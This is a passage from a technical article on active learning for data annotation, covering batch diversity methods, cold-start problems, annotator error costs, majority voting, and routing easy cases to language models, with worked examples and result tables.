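| Open a savings account online | Finance | 0.04 |

Top-k selection picks the three weight-loss ads, which should almost certainly get the same label. A clustered rule picks the most uncertain ad from each group, so the annotators also label the ads about the actor's looks and the bank.

Scores based on disagreement within an ensemble have the same weakness. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) found in *BatchBALD* that taking the cases with the highest BALD scores produces redundant batches and sometimes does worse than random selection. Their alternative gives the whole batch a joint score, the mutual information between the model's parameters and all the labels in the batch. It builds the batch one case at a time, always adding the case that raises this score most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score.

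The joint score counts a near-copy for less than its individual score. If half of an ensemble gives an ad a 0.9 probability of being clickbait and the other half gives it 0.1, the ad's BALD score is 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example. Two near-copies of that ad have a summed score of 1.06 bits but a joint score of 0.74, because the second adds only 0.21. A different ad with the same BALD score would add the full 0.53 if the ensemble's split on it were unrelated to its split on the first ad.

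The discount shrinks when labels are noisy, because a repeat label helps average out the noise. If the two halves predict 0.7 and 0.3, the first label gives 0.12 bits and labelling a copy adds another 0.10. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows BatchBALD picking the same point twice for this reason, and proposes a rule that penalises similar cases directly.

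### Questions the model can't learn to answer

Even a varied batch can be wasted on cases that are too hard for the model. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets that were already labeled, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. In each round, they added 10% of the pool to the training data and retrained the model. No method consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

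To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the full labelled pool and tracked how much probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, that probability stayed low throughout. They read 100 such questions from each of the two large datasets. Many in the first required reading text in the picture or outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car. Those in the second often needed several steps of reasoning or were underspecified, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

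Karamcheti and colleagues call groups of unlearnable cases *collective outliers*. A large group can fill most of a batch and leave the model still uncertain about the group in the next round, whereas a single strange case uses only one label. The selection methods picked questions from these groups heavily in early rounds and moved to easier ones only as fewer were left. Removing the half of the pool that the model learned least from made the methods two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing 25% or 10% helped less.

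That filter needed a label for every case in the pool, so a working annotation loop couldn't use it. A practical substitute is to let annotators mark cases as unanswerable and train a small classifier to keep similar ones out of later batches. Which cases are unlearnable also depends on the model. The models of 2021 failed on questions about text in pictures because they couldn't read, but a model that can read might learn from the same labels.

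One of the experiments also left little room for any method to improve accuracy. On the dataset of 400,000 questions, a model that started with half the labels gained only 2% in accuracy from the other half. Results for text classification are better. *ActiveLLM* (Bayer and Reuter, 2024) reviews earlier work on BERT, a small language model often used as a classifier, and similar models. Most of the studies found some improvement over random selection, though three had mixed results.

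### Confident mistakes stay in the pool

Suppose a classifier is at least 95% confident on 90,000 ads in a pool of 100,000, and wrong on 3% of those, or 2,700 ads. A batch of the 500 ads it is least confident about contains none of these mistakes, and retraining on it may not change the model's predictions for them.

A misplaced early decision boundary causes the same trouble. Dasgupta's four-cluster example shows this, and *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) gives a similar one with two crescent-shaped classes.

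Spreading the batch across the pool can help find cases the model has confidently misclassified, but only if the batch sometimes includes cases the model classifies with high confidence. Choosing the most uncertain case in every cluster will include one from a confidently misclassified cluster, as long as the clustering separates that cluster from the others. Discarding all the confident cases first would exclude the whole cluster.

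### Ways to spread a batch

Under the clustered rule in the ad example, the model turns each case into a list of features, software groups cases with similar features, and the most uncertain case or cases from each group go to annotators. Google's loop for ads also used clusters. A common variant first keeps only the most uncertain cases and then clusters those. This gives annotators fewer easy cases but misses cases that the model confidently gets wrong.

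Other methods choose a set that covers the pool, without forming clusters first. Arabelly and colleagues describe three:

- *K-center* makes the largest distance from any case to its nearest selected case as small as possible.
- *Facility location* makes the total similarity between every case and its nearest selected case as large as possible.
- *Determinantal selection* favours sets whose feature vectors span a large volume. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity s, the quantity it maximises is 1 − s², which is 0 for exact copies and 1 for unrelated cases.

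K-center is vulnerable to outliers. Suppose eight cases lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, and only two can be labeled. K-center picks 10 and 30, so one label goes to the outlier and none to the group near 0. Facility location, measuring similarity by distance, picks 1 and 12, one from each of the two groups. Determinantal selection tends to take cases from the edges of the pool, so it may also pick unusual ones.

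These methods use no uncertainty scores in their basic form. BADGE, which *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019) introduced, combines uncertainty and variety in one calculation. It treats the model's own top prediction as if it were the correct label and works out how training on that label would change the model's last layer. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) gives the formula for the part of this change that belongs to class i:

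gᵢ = (pᵢ − 1[i is the predicted class]) × h

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i, h is the list of features, and the bracket is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. For an ad with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the multipliers of h are −0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. For an ad with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, they are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. If the two ads' features are of similar size, the uncertain ad's vector is almost 30 times as long.

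BADGE then picks cases one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between a case's vector and the nearest one already chosen. Near-copies have almost the same vector, so once one is in the batch, BADGE is unlikely to pick the others. Confident cases all have vectors close to zero, so if BADGE picks one, it is also unlikely to pick the rest, including those the model got wrong.

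BADGE is hard to apply to a model that writes text, because every token in the vocabulary counts as a class. With 4,096 features and 128,000 tokens, the vector for a single prediction has over 500 million entries. BADGE is better suited to a classifier with a small output layer, though it is still much slower than ranking by entropy.

### The cold start

Early in a loop, the model has seen so few labels that its uncertainty scores may be little better than noise, which researchers call the *cold start* problem. Maekawa, Zhang and colleagues found that existing methods often underperform when people label interactively on a small budget.

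Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that better uncertainty scores wouldn't solve the problem, because small and large budgets call for opposite kinds of cases. Their theory divides the pool into an easy region and a hard one, each learned separately. In one example, the easy region holds 80% of the cases and the model learns it ten times as fast. After m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the error is:

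error = 0.8 × e^(−m₁) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1 × m₂)

One unit of labels here can stand for any number of real labels. After one unit of random labelling, extra labels in the easy region reduce the error about 18 times as fast as extra labels in the hard region. The two rates are equal after about 4.7 units. After ten units, the easy region is almost fully learned, and extra labels in the hard region reduce the error about 60 times as fast as those in the easy region.

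Hacohen and colleagues turned this into *TypiClust*, a method for small labelling budgets. It uses features from an image model trained without labels to divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labelled cases after the round. It then picks the most typical case from each of the largest clusters that have no labelled case yet. The most typical case is the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

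Tests of TypiClust used image datasets, with the existing labels in place of annotators' answers. With one to ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust clearly beat random selection, while the uncertainty-based rules matched random selection or did worse. Clustering and typicality were both necessary, because taking a random case from each cluster gave poorer results, as did taking typical cases without clustering.

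To separate the cold start from bad uncertainty estimates, Hacohen and colleagues ran a further experiment. They trained a network on the entire labelled dataset and used its margins to choose cases for a new network with very few labels. Choosing the most uncertain cases still worked badly, even worse than using the new network's own unreliable scores. They suggest that unreliable scores do less harm because choosing by them is closer to random selection.

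A developer rarely knows in advance whether a budget counts as small. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, a procedure that compares the two kinds of selection with random choice before choosing one. Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce it and got inconsistent results about whether their budget was small. SelectAL also requires training the model many times.

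Bae and colleagues' own method, *Uncertainty Herding*, moves gradually from typical cases to uncertain ones. It gives a set of labelled and selected cases S the score:

coverage(S) = average over the pool of U(x) × the similarity between x and its nearest case in S

U(x) is the model's uncertainty about case x. The rule adds whichever case raises the coverage most, then repeats until the batch is full. Before each round, it adjusts two settings:

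1. It holds back some of the labels and uses them to recalibrate the model's confidence. A poor model that is well calibrated is about equally unsure of everything, so at first U(x) hardly varies and the rule picks representative cases.
2. It sets the radius within which cases count as similar to the smallest distance between any two labelled cases. As labels accumulate, the radius shrinks until each case covers little besides itself, and the rule picks the most uncertain ones.

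The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with random selection, in percentage points, on two image datasets. MaxHerding is the same method without the uncertainty term.

| Method | CIFAR-100: low budget | CIFAR-100: middle | CIFAR-100: high | ImageNet: low | ImageNet: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.7 | −2.9 | −0.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Margin | −0.3 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
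| BADGE | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| K-center | −4.5 | −11 | −9.6 | −6.6 | −12 |
| TypiClust | 3.3 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | 4.1 | 2.8 | −2.2 | 10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | 5.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 2.0 |

Uncertainty Herding had the best average for every dataset and budget range that Bae and colleagues tested, while K-center did worse than random selection in all of them. The ImageNet experiments are the closest to fine-tuning a language model, because they trained a small output network on the frozen features of a pretrained model. There, even entropy and margin beat random selection on a low budget, so a good pretrained model may reduce the cold-start problem. But the evidence comes from images with simulated annotators, and language models may behave differently.

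### Letting a large model choose the first cases

For text, a large language model can pick the first cases without any training on the task. Bayer and Reuter's method, ActiveLLM, prompts a model such as GPT-4 to think step by step and choose 32 texts from an unlabelled list for a human to annotate. To test it, Bayer and Reuter took the true labels from an existing dataset, trained BERT on the 32 labelled texts, and compared the result with training on 32 texts chosen at random.

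Bayer and Reuter tested this on eight standard language tasks, showing 200 texts per task to GPT-4. Its choices improved BERT's accuracy on all eight, but by less than one percentage point on four of them. The largest gain was on movie-review sentiment, where accuracy rose from 56.0% to 73.1%. Mistral Large had the best average of the models tested, although its choices did slightly worse than random ones on one task.

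These gains are uncertain because each task had only one random set of 32 texts as its baseline. The scores average five training runs on the same texts, so an unlucky draw would affect all five. In a test on Twitter posts about cybersecurity that used five different draws, GPT-4's choices raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.68 to 0.72, or to 0.73 when the prompt included the annotators' guidelines. But two of the seven prompts Bayer and Reuter tried on this data did worse than random selection.

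The advantage also fades as labels accumulate. In a longer run on the sentiment task, with 25 new labels per round, choosing cases with GPT-4 helped up to about 100 labels, after which random selection mostly matched it. Using GPT-4 for the first 50 labels and entropy after that beat entropy alone, also until about 100 labels. A large model therefore seems most useful for choosing the first batch or two. Since a large model could often label the texts itself, using one only to choose cases makes most sense when cost or privacy requires a small model in daily use and people have to provide the labels.

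### Batch size, retraining and the random audit

Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, ran a loop with live annotators to detect online gender-based violence in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. They began with 50 to 100 posts per language, chosen by clustering for variety. The second batch had 100 to 137 posts, and from then on they chose posts for both uncertainty and variety. In total, annotators labelled about 1,000 posts per language, from pools of roughly 4,800 to 8,700.

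Small early batches unexpectedly made it easier to correct the annotation guidelines. After each of the first two batches, the researchers met the annotators to discuss disagreements and found gaps in the guidelines, such as how to label female slurs aimed at men. They revised the guidelines and had earlier posts labelled again, which would have taken much more work after a first batch of 1,000. Fine-tuning on the finished dataset improved detection, though that alone doesn't show that labelling randomly chosen posts would have done worse.

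Smaller batches keep the scores up to date but require more rounds, and annotators may have to wait while the model retrains and rescores the pool. Compared with leading methods, Maekawa and colleagues' hybrid method, TYROUGE, selected cases up to 11 times faster and cut labelling costs by up to 43%, at similar accuracy. Developers can also save time by selecting cases with a smaller model than the one they are training. According to Bayer and Reuter's review, this tends to reduce the benefit of selection, but a compressed version of the final model can work about as well as the model itself. Choosing a single batch in advance, as in Arabelly and colleagues' experiments, avoids the wait between rounds.

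Each round of training can start afresh or continue from the last round's model. Bae and colleagues always started afresh, from random or pretrained weights. For a language model, that means returning to the same pretrained version and training on every label collected so far. This prevents the model from carrying over patterns learned from an early, unrepresentative batch, but it takes more computation. If each of five rounds adds 400 labels and makes one pass through its data, starting afresh processes 6,000 examples in total. Continuing from the last model and training only on the new labels processes 2,000, but risks making the model worse on the cases it learned earlier.

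Part of each batch should go to an audit, whatever rule selects the rest. A batch of 500 could contain 400 selected cases, 50 drawn at random from the whole pool and 50 drawn at random from the cases on which the model is most confident, though the exact split is a matter of judgement. A misclassified cluster holding 5% of the pool, like the one in Dasgupta's example, has a 92% chance of appearing at least once among the 50 cases drawn from the whole pool.

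Labelling high-confidence cases can reveal mistakes that uncertainty scores can't find. If 3% of the confident predictions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of including at least one mistake. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 39%, so developers should pool the results of several rounds before concluding that the model's confidence is justified. Finding no mistakes in 300 random high-confidence cases would put the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When annotators find a mistake, they can label that case's nearest neighbours to see whether the model gets the whole group wrong. Developers need to record the cases drawn from the whole pool separately, because a test set made from selected cases gives a biased estimate of accuracy.

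## Getting reliable labels for the hardest cases

An annotation loop sends people the cases the model is least certain about. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, but that experiments with simulated annotators treat every case as equally quick to label. Live annotators may take longer over the selected cases and get more of them wrong. These problems, which the simulations hide, can use up whatever effort the selection saved.

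The cases that are hard for models overlap only partly with those that are hard for people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight image classifiers to name the emotion on a face, using photographs that up to ten people had already labelled. The people had disagreed on 88% of the faces that the models disagreed on, and on 59% of those that the models agreed on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers 14 studies, likewise finds that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human coders.

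### Error rates and labelling time with live annotators

Few studies have measured how selecting uncertain cases affects real annotators, and those studies are small. In one of the earliest, *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker had two astrophysics students mark names and technical terms in 1,000 random sentences from astronomy abstracts. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how strongly two models disagreed about them. The students agreed with each other less on the top-ranked sentences and generally spent longer on each word. Both effects were weak, with correlations no stronger than −0.15 for agreement and 0.22 for time.

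Selection still reduced the amount of text to label when the same students worked in a live loop, labelling 50 selected sentences per batch. The model reached an F1 score of 76 after about 24,000 selected tokens, 38.5% fewer than the roughly 39,000 it needed with random text. Selection would have saved no time if each selected token had taken about 1.6 times as long to label as a random one, but the times that Hachey and colleagues plotted vary by less than that.

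*An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017) reports a less encouraging result from two nurses who marked medical problems, treatments and lab tests in clinical notes. Each nurse spent two hours on random sentences and, a week later, two hours on sentences chosen for uncertainty and variety.

| Measure | Nurse 1: random | Nurse 1: selected | Nurse 2: random | Nurse 2: selected |
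|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per minute | 5.53 | 1.97 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Words per minute | 68 | 53 | 62 | 54 |
| Medical terms marked per minute | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| F1 of the nurse's labels | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| F1 of the model after two hours | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

The nurses labelled the selected sentences as accurately as the random ones, but took longer over each. This was mostly because the selected sentences were longer, averaging 27 words against 11 or 12, but the nurses also got through 13–21% fewer words per minute. Selection helped one nurse's model and hurt the other's, although it had beaten random sampling in a simulation that assumed every word took the same time to label. Both nurses did the random sentences first, so any benefit from practice would have favoured selection.

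Slower labelling can be worthwhile when a category is rare. In *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection*, Varadarajan, Juhng and colleagues (2023) timed annotators as they looked for tweets that express two conflicting beliefs. Annotators took 12.0 seconds per tweet when tweets were chosen at random, 12.8 when they were chosen by entropy, and 13.6 when they were chosen for the highest predicted probability of a conflict. They rated this last group the hardest. However, only 3.2% of the random tweets contained a conflict, compared with 6.8% of those chosen by entropy and 7.6% of those chosen by predicted probability. Finding one example therefore took about 370 seconds with random selection, 190 with entropy and 180 with predicted probability. The percentages come from only 125 tweets per selection method, and the labels were not very reliable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 between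 two annotators.

*dopanim* (2024) found a similar slowdown with images of look-alike animals. Annotators had taken almost a second longer on average to label the images that uncertainty sampling picked, though their times varied widely.

Only one of these studies, by Chen and colleagues, compared labels on selected and random cases with a reference standard. So there is decent evidence that selected cases take longer to label, some evidence that annotators disagree more about them, and very little about how often annotators get them wrong.

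### What a random error costs

The cost of an error is easier to work out than its frequency. Take two answers to a prompt, A and B, that are almost equally good. A careful annotator would prefer A with probability p, close to 0.5. If annotators accidentally flip a share e of their choices, the probability that they record A is:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

A change in p now changes q by only (1 − 2e) times as much. If 30% of the choices are flipped, a 60% preference for A appears as 54%, so A's margin over an even split shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

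*Fisher information* measures how much one label reveals about p. It is the square of that multiplier divided by the variance of the label:

information = (1 − 2e)² ÷ [q(1 − q)]

Without errors, a label's information would be 1 ÷ [p(1 − p)]. When p is close to 0.5, so is q, and both variances are about 0.25. They cancel in the ratio, so a label with errors carries about (1 − 2e)² of the information in one without.

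| Share of labels flipped | Information left in each label | Labels needed to match one error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |

If annotators mislabel 10% of random cases and 30% of selected ones, a selected case must be four times as informative as a random one to be equally worth labeling. If it also takes 7% longer to label, as the tweets chosen by entropy did, it must be about 4.3 times as informative. The 30% is an assumption for illustration, and the nurses' results suggest that the gap in error rates may sometimes be close to zero.

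Annotator errors lower ensemble scores in much the same way. In the earlier example, two ensemble members gave the unfamiliar ad probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for a BALD score of 0.53 bits if the annotator makes no errors. If the annotator flips 10% of labels, the members' predictions of the recorded label move to 0.82 and 0.18, and the score drops to 0.32 bits. At 30%, it drops to 0.075 bits. A selection rule that ignores annotator error will therefore overvalue cases that people can't label reliably.

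Labeling errors remove more information from clear-cut comparisons than from even ones. If careful annotators would choose A 90% of the time, flipping 10% of their choices leaves 39% of the information, because the flips add a lot of variance to labels that had little. All these figures assume random errors. Systematic errors, such as those from annotators swayed by a model's suggestions, don't average out with more labels.

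### Another label or another case

One remedy for unreliable labels is to have several people label the same case and take the majority vote. If each annotator is right with probability a, and they make mistakes independently, the majority of three is right with probability 3a² − 2a³. The gain is small when annotators are close to guessing.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three | Information: three labels on one case | Information: one label on each of three cases |
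|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.89 | 1.92 |

The last two columns apply the (1 − 2e)² formula and assume that all three cases are equally useful. Under that assumption, spreading the labels over new cases is always better than repeating them on one. Repetition becomes worthwhile when the pool has few other good cases. At 70% accuracy, the two extra labels on the same case add 0.08 each, while a label on a new case adds 0.16, so repeating is better if the new case is less than half as informative. At 90% accuracy, the new case would have to be less than a fifth as informative.

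Developers can get the same result as a three-person majority vote with fewer labels by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. Varadarajan and colleagues broke ties this way. With annotators who are right 70% of the time, this takes an average of 2.42 labels per case instead of three. If the third person is an expert, the procedure is called *adjudication*, and the result can be better than a vote among equals. Adjudication costs more per disputed case, and it doesn't correct cases where the first two annotators make the same mistake.

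Repeated labels are most useful in the test set, where errors distort every later measurement of the model. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) hired six crowdworkers to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Three or six people labelled each of the 1,200 comments set aside for evaluation, while each of the 3,800 training comments got one label.

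To check the majority labels, a domain expert labelled 120 of the evaluation comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual crowdworkers, compared with 0.47 between pairs of crowdworkers. We would expect this gap if much of the crowd's disagreement came from individual mistakes, which a majority vote can remove. The results also suggest that it makes sense to have an expert label the comments on which the crowd is split.

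### Clearer questions and an "unclear" option

Better instructions can help more than extra labels, because they improve every label. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators a single question, whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. Agreement was poor, at 0.175 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. They then split the task into two questions, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

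With the two questions, agreement was 0.49 in a new pilot and 0.43 in the main round, now measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The change of measure makes the size of the improvement uncertain. Splitting the question also showed that annotators agreed more about whether a comment mentioned immigrants than about whether it was hostile.

A short pilot can expose gaps in the guidelines before they affect many labels. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators worked through about 50 examples, asked questions and got revised instructions before the main round, in which five people labelled each example. All five labels differed on only about 1% of the examples, which the paper presents as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. That evidence is weak, because a gap in the guidelines usually splits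 annotators into two groups, not five. In the loop on gender-based violence, for example, annotators had no rule for female slurs aimed at men, a gap that would divide them over whether such posts count.

In that loop, Zhang and colleagues assigned each language two live annotators and an expert, who settled the annotators' disagreements together with the lead researcher. Before adjudication, agreement on whether a post was about gender ranged from an alpha of 0.40 in Arabic to 0.66 in French. Annotators could also mark a post as "Unsure", and only eight of the roughly 3,000 posts still had that label in the final data. We can't tell from the final count how often annotators chose it at first.

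An "unclear" option keeps guesses out of the training data. An annotator might know the answer to 40 cases in a batch of 100 and guess on the other 60. If half the guesses are wrong, the error rate is 30%, and each label carries 16% of the information in a reliable one, so the batch is worth 16 reliable labels. If the annotator marks the 60 cases as unclear instead, the batch is worth 40. In general, when an annotator knows a share k of the answers, each case is worth an average of k² reliable labels if they guess on the rest and k if they mark the rest as unclear.

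That calculation depends on people knowing when they are guessing. Some will be sure of a wrong answer, and others will use the option to get through difficult work faster. Developers can discourage this shortcut by asking for a reason, such as missing context or two plausible readings. The reason also helps developers decide whether to show the annotator more text, revise the guidelines or drop the case.

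*Anytime Active Learning* (Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic, 2014) studies a loop that asks for a label before the annotator has finished reading, for example after 25 words. Each label takes less time, but annotators are more likely to be unable to give one and to need the option to skip the case. Stopping early seems especially risky on uncertain cases, where the deciding detail may come late in the text.

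### Disagreement that reflects ambiguity or values

Annotators will still disagree on some cases even with good instructions. In one comment from Hakimi and colleagues' data, the writer says to take people as they are and not as they should be, then adds "Leitkultur", a charged German term for a national culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. The writer is probably being sarcastic, but could be mocking either the demand for assimilation or the call for tolerance. More labels from the same crowd would show how many people read the comment each way, but a majority for one reading would not make it correct.

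In other cases annotators agree on what the text means but not on how to label it. Pairs of annotators in the same study agreed 56–69% of the time on the most contested topics, compared with over 90% on the clearest. A majority vote would record a 60–40 split as "hostile", and the model would learn to be more certain than the annotators were. Training on the share of votes preserves the split, but estimating that share precisely takes many labels. For a 60–40 case, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten labels and still about five with 100.

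Choosing the annotators then becomes part of defining the task. For the data on gender-based violence, Zhang and colleagues recruited only women, partly because the judgements of a targeted group often differ from the majority's and a majority vote can hide them. Hakimi and colleagues' six annotators were mostly white, all lived in Germany, and had not been screened for their political views. A more varied group might have distinguished hostility from criticism of policy differently. Developers need to decide before the loop starts whose judgement the labels should represent, because a selection rule can only choose cases for the annotators already recruited.

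Uncertainty sampling also cannot find all the contested cases. In Singh and Pakrashi's tests, all eight models gave the same answer on 33.5% of the faces even though people disagreed about them. For a set of everyday objects and animals, the figure was 50.4%. The second figure is probably too high, because about 50 people labelled each of those images and a single mistake counted as disagreement. If each person made a mistake 1% of the time, about 40% of clear images would have at least one dissenter. Using the whole spread of votes is less sensitive to single mistakes, and by that measure the correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.55. Finding the cases that divide people most therefore requires a separate search, for instance by collecting several labels on a random part of each batch.

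### Choosing the annotator along with the case

A standard loop assumes an annotator who always answers, is always right and charges the same for every case. *Proactive learning* drops these assumptions and chooses the case and the annotator together. Yan and colleagues proposed one such rule in 2011, which *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) restates. In simplified form, it picks the case x and the annotator a that minimise:

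η × [logit Q(x)]² + eₐ(x)

Q(x) is the model's probability that x is positive. The logit of Q(x) is ln[Q(x) ÷ (1 − Q(x))], which is 0 when Q(x) is 0.5. The score eₐ(x) estimates how unreliable annotator a is on cases like x, and η sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose η is 1 and the model is split 50–50 on a case for which the best annotator has a noise score of 0.4. The total for this case is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. A second case has a probability of 0.6 and an annotator with a noise score of 0.1, so its total is 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.26. The rule selects the second case, even though the model is more certain about it, because an annotator can label it well. Plain uncertainty sampling would select the first.

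Estimating eₐ(x) is difficult. A developer needs either some cases with trusted answers or enough overlap between annotators to see who departs from the consensus, and both use up labels. On questions of value, a score based on consensus also penalises annotators who hold a minority view.

The selection rule can also account for annotation time. The same review describes how Haertel and colleagues chose cases by return on investment, the expected benefit of a label divided by its cost. For the two nurses, this would have ranked long sentences lower unless their extra content justified the extra time. Chen and colleagues proposed using their recorded times to predict how long a new sentence would take to annotate.

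### Sending easy cases to a model

A language model can be one of the annotators. Usually, people label the cases on which the model in training is least certain, and a larger language model labels the rest. In *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this approach on two financial and two medical tasks, with a budget of 200 human labels and 800 from GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned Dolly 2.0, a small open model, over five rounds.

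In each round, software groups a random part of the pool into clusters and takes the case nearest the centre of each. People label the most uncertain of these cases, and GPT-3.5 labels the rest. People go first because GPT-3.5's prompt for each case includes the most similar cases that people have already labelled. Half the human budget goes into the first round, a quarter into the second and so on, so that GPT-3.5 has good examples early.

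The mixture of human and GPT-3.5 labels did better than 600 human labels on all four tasks, and on two of them it came within 1.4 percentage points of 1,000 human labels. It beat 1,000 labels from GPT-3.5 alone by 7 to 20 points. But the human labels came from existing datasets, so the simulated annotators were no slower or less accurate on the uncertain cases. At a 30% error rate, the 200 most important labels would have lost most of their value. The result also doesn't separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of the examples in the prompt.

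Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2024), in *Enhancing Text Classification through LLM-Driven Active Learning and Human Annotation*, also divided the labelling between people and GPT-3.5 according to the model's uncertainty. They report much lower labelling costs with equal or better accuracy on three public datasets, covering film reviews, fake news and film genres.

Preference pairs can be split up in the same way. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 6,766 pairs that people had compared. The reward model scores most new pairs, and the uncertain ones go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The routing score estimates only epistemic uncertainty, by measuring how far a pair lies from the training data. A pair isn't sent to DeepSeek-R1 just because its two answers are about equally good,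 since a stronger judge could add little.

Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
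| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge achieved most of the gain from sending them all. On ordinary chat questions, the combination was correct 98.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for the judge alone. The uncertain pairs were harder for the judge too. At the highest routing rate on RM-Bench, the evaluation took 15% longer with uncertain pairs than with random ones.

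The benefit was smaller once Xu and colleagues used the rankings to train a language model. When about 18% of pairs went to the judge, the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, was 29.8% if those pairs were the uncertain ones and 28.5% if they were random. It was 28.1% without the judge. On another benchmark, random routing did slightly better when the judge saw only about 6.5% of the pairs. No people took part in the routing, and the judge's verdicts didn't go back into the reward model's training data, so this was not a full annotation loop. Human annotators could replace the judge, though they might make more errors on uncertain pairs than DeepSeek-R1.

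Another way to choose which cases to send to annotators is to look for disagreement between language models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was. Models from different companies disagreed more than models from the same company, while asking a model to imitate different experts produced little variation. Selecting cases by disagreement can give annotators a lot of work. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the examples in a safety dataset.

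Price is now a strong argument for using models more widely. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents for each crowdworker's label and 0.1 cents for each label from GPT-5.2, roughly an eightieth as much. Under the (1 − 2e)² formula, 80 model labels are worth more than one perfect human label unless the model's error rate is above about 44%. This assumes that there are many equally useful cases to label and that errors are random, but a model's errors often aren't. Every model Hakimi and colleagues tried labelled far more comments about border control as hostile than people did.

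Nevertheless, three of the four classifiers they tested did better when trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 than on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. The advantage depended partly on the two-question format, which helped GPT-5.2 as it had helped people.

Classifiers trained on model labels tended to make more of their errors with high confidence than those trained on human labels. The share of errors made with more than 90% confidence was 2–14% with human labels, 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels, and 21–39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Routing by uncertainty misses these errors, so the random audit of high-confidence cases is more important when the labels come from a model.

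## Fine-tuning on class labels and written answers

Uncertainty-based selection has worked better for class labels than for written answers. Even with class labels, much of the benefit seems to come from finding more examples of rare categories, and few experiments show how much selecting uncertain cases helps beyond that.

### Google's advertising loop

Krause and Chang had experts label similar ads that the model had put in opposite categories. They tested this loop on two versions of Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. The agreement figures in the table are Cohen's kappa values.

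| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels used for fine-tuning | 400–450 | About 250 |
| Experts' agreement with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd's agreement with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
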